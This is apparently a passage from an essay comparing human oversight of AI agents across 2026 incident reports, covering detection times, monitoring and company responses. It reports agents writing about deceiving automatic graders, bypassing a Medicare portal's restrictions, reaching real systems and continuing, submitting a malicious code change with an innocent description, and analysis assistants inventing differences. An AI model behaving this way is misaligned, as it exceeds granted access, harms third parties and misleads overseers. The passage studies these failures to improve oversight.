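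Reading the agents' written reasoning would have revealed more. OpenAI found that the agents wrote very explicitly about trying to deceive the automatic graders. There was little evidence that they tried to deceive human reviewers, and Greenblatt (2026), summarising the outside investigation, likewise says that agents only rarely seemed motivated to do so. But OpenAI's monitoring of written reasoning had concentrated on its staff's use of coding agents rather than on research tests like this one, and nobody had the job of reading the records at the time, although they showed the failure.

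### Three incidents found in two days

OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to search its own records. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that the earliest incidents happened in April. Anthropic began its review on 23 July, stopped all its cybersecurity tests that day, and had identified all three incidents by 24 July. It notified the affected organisations on 27 July and went public on 30 July. The two organisations it had reached by then had not noticed the incidents.

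The review covered 141,006 test runs, of which six had led to unauthorised access to real systems. Anthropic had told its models that they were in a simulation without internet access, but a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, which ran the test environment, had left that access open. Both companies could have checked the connection beforehand or read the logs more thoroughly. Responsibility may have been diffused between them, as Gaube and colleagues feared could happen with two overseers.

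The three models involved reacted differently to signs that their targets were real. Opus 4.7 recognised that it had reached a real company's systems but carried on. Mythos 5 considered the possibility that it was on the real internet, then reasoned that it was not. A newer research model concluded that its target was real and stopped. Anthropic warns against drawing firm conclusions from three uncontrolled cases, although the pattern is consistent with newer models behaving better.

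Instructors worry that a model will recognise a rehearsal and behave better than usual. The Mythos 5 case is the most awkward for overseers because the model instead mistook a real situation for a rehearsal and behaved worse. An overseer who reads in a model's reasoning that a target is simulated should therefore check whether that is true.

### The Medicare portal

On 18 June 2026, an OpenAI agent gained access to an Australian government website that publishes statistics on Medicare, the public health insurance scheme. TechRadar's *'This situation is obviously unacceptable'* reports that OpenAI had given the agent a research task about public spending on medicine during an internal test. When the site refused some of its requests, the agent got around the restrictions, opened non-public files and wrote files to a server. The government said the agent had not accessed individual medical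 records.

OpenAI discovered the breach on 11 August, according to TechRadar. Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI AI Agent Breaches Australia's Medicare Portal* reports that OpenAI found it during a review of agent activity, begun partly because of the Hugging Face breach. According to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI's agent got into a Medicare portal in June* (2026), which draws on the Guardian's reporting, OpenAI notified the Australian agency on 10 September by writing to a public inbox that staff checked once a day. The agency informed Australia's cyber-intelligence service on 15 September. The breach became public around 24 September, when Coker's *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal* (2026) reported the government's announcement.

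The agency's security staff had evidently not raised the alarm, and NDTV Profit's *'Utterly Unacceptable'* reports that an inquiry will examine how security teams missed the intrusion. About a month passed between discovery and notification, during which the agency could not look for damage or close the security gap. OpenAI has said that it wanted to finish investigating before giving a detailed account, and that it should have shared its preliminary findings sooner.

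### Time to discovery

The time between a failure and its discovery is one of the few measures that can be compared across incident reports. It should be kept separate from the time taken to tell the victims or the public, which depends on a company's decisions rather than its overseers' vigilance.

| | Hugging Face | Anthropic's three incidents | Medicare portal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Event | 11–13 July | Earliest in April | 18 June |
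| Developer found out | 20 July | 23–24 July | 11 August |
| What led to the discovery | Alert about a later attack, then an investigation | Review of old test runs | Review of old agent activity |
| Time to discovery by the developer | 9 days | About 12 to 16 weeks for the earliest | 54 days |
| Developer told those affected | 20 July | 27 July | 10 September |
| Public disclosure | 16 July by Hugging Face, 21 July by OpenAI | 30 July | Around 24 September |

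The figure of nine days for Hugging Face depends on the date from which the delay is measured. OpenAI took 23 days to understand how serious the problem was, counting from the first alert about the agents' behaviour on 27 June, or about eight weeks, counting from the internal team's observation in May. An organisation that uses this measure should record separately when somebody first saw a sign of the failure, when somebody understood it and when somebody stopped it. More monitoring would shorten the delay before somebody sees a sign, but shortening the delay between seeing it and stopping the failure requires better rules or more practice.

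In the other two cases, the failures took a long time to discover mainly because nobody had looked for them. Once Anthropic searched its records, it needed only about a day to find incidents that had been there for months. This partly contradicts the idea that AI failures escape notice because they are subtle, though the table would not include failures too subtle for a review to find.

Undiscovered failures also make the average time to discovery look shorter than it is. Suppose ten breaches happen in June, and reviewers find five of them after two weeks and the other five after a year. In October, the average for the known cases is two weeks, but the average for all ten is 27 weeks.

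### What the companies changed

OpenAI's plan gives responders a new role. The company is extending automatic monitoring of models' written reasoning and actions, and aims to cover every use in which a model has access to tools. It aims to notify staff within 30 minutes after a monitor flags concerning activity. The most serious alerts page someone at any hour, and that person may end the experiment. Teams are expected to pause the activity if they cannot conclusively show within 30 minutes that an alert is false. OpenAI is also working on a way to stop tests automatically if nobody answers, and intends to define who decides on pauses, isolation and restarts.

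The 30-minute rule resembles the FAA's suggestion that the monitoring pilot take over when two challenges have brought no correction. Both allow an overseer to act without being certain there is a problem. The 30-minute rule would have changed the expected response on 27 June, because the responders had established that the activity was real. On 19 July, by comparison, about five and a half hours passed between the alert and the first steps to stop the tests. The rule may be hard to keep up if false alarms are frequent, since people who have repeatedly paused harmless experiments will be tempted to judge the next alert conclusively false.

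OpenAI claims that its current monitoring would have paged the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. This is plausible, since the agents discussed their plans openly, but OpenAI improved its search for such behaviour after learning what to look for. A page would have helped only if the person who received it had stopped the test.

Anthropic promised to expand its continuous monitoring of test records, improve its tools for investigating them and check its outside partners more rigorously. OpenAI has also announced tripwires and automated attacks to test whether its technical controls work. Neither company's published plan includes rehearsals for the people who receive the alerts. OpenAI could run one with little extra equipment by inserting a realistic alert during a normal shift and timing how long staff take to pause the activity. The alert should differ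 from the one on 27 June, since the team now knows the right response to that one.

### Investigating with one of the models involved

A human-AI oversight team also carried out the outside investigation. Wijk and Cotra work for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, and Greenblatt works for Redwood Research, which studies AI safety. The three spent six days at OpenAI and had about 1,300 records of agents' actions and reasoning, many of them millions of tokens long. If each record were only one million tokens long, one person reading full time would still need more than 30 years to read them all. The investigators therefore gave most of the analysis to agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that had taken part in the attack.

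These AI assistants missed a large amount of data while preparing an early chart, and one invented differences between two sets of records. They also tended to adopt the point of view of the agents they were reading about. In one case, an agent used stolen credentials to propose a malicious change to Hugging Face's code and gave it an innocent description. The assistant's summary did not make clear that this was malicious and deceptive. The investigators asked a second assistant to review the episode, and it suggested that the first might have made the behaviour sound too worrying, partly because other agents on the message board had approved the change.

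A second opinion from the same model was therefore no help where it was most needed. Wijk and colleagues did not catch their assistants lying, but they say they might have missed it. They checked what they could by hand, for example by trying to trace 100 randomly chosen messages to the agents that had sent them. This showed that few agents were missing from their data, but it could not show whether the assistants had interpreted the agents' behaviour correctly. A model from another developer might have had different biases, although models from different companies share many errors too.

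The investigators were also less independent than the NTSB had been in Tempe. They took no payment apart from free use of OpenAI's model. But OpenAI set the dates they could examine and could remove non-public information from their report. The investigators acknowledge that worries about discouraging other companies from inviting outsiders influenced some of their drafting decisions, though they stand by their conclusions. A commenter on the LessWrong version of *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* called for the same level of access and editorial independence as the NTSB has. The agreed scope excluded the effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards, so the only public account of the decision on 27 June is OpenAI's.

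### Catches that nobody reports

Incident reports are a poor basis for comparing ways of organising oversight, because failures prompt them. If a responder at another company stopped a similar test in March after a similar alert, there was no breach and probably no public report. One successful catch is on record only because it was part of a larger failure. In one of Anthropic's incidents, a model published a malicious software package, and the public registry's automatic security system removed it after about an hour, by which time it had run on 15 computers.

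A decision that turned out badly is hard to judge without a record of similar decisions that turned out well. Suppose on-call staff allow 200 suspicious tests to continue, and one proves harmful. Letting that test continue would look careless if an equally well-informed team had stopped it and only five others, but defensible if stopping it would have meant stopping all 200. OpenAI has published the outcome of the alerts that preceded the breach, but not how its staff handled all the other alerts.

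These reports also lack a comparison group. Nobody can rerun the night in Tempe with a second person in the car, and fatal crashes are too rare for the record of Uber's two-person crews to show whether a second person helps prevent them. Anthropic's review does include the total number of runs, so we can calculate a rate of six in 141,006, or about one in 23,500. But that rate covers only the cases the review found, and it measures how often the tests went wrong rather than how well anybody was watching.

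Aviation has partly solved this problem by recording failures that people survived. The BEA could compare Flight 447 with earlier flights whose crews had kept control after losing their airspeed readings at cruising altitude. NASA has collected confidential reports of near misses from US pilots since 1976. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* describes a similar proposal for AI companies to log incidents systematically and investigate the most serious ones, ideally with independent researchers. The logs would be more useful for designing oversight teams if they also included alerts that overseers handled well, with the time each alert arrived, who saw it and what they did.
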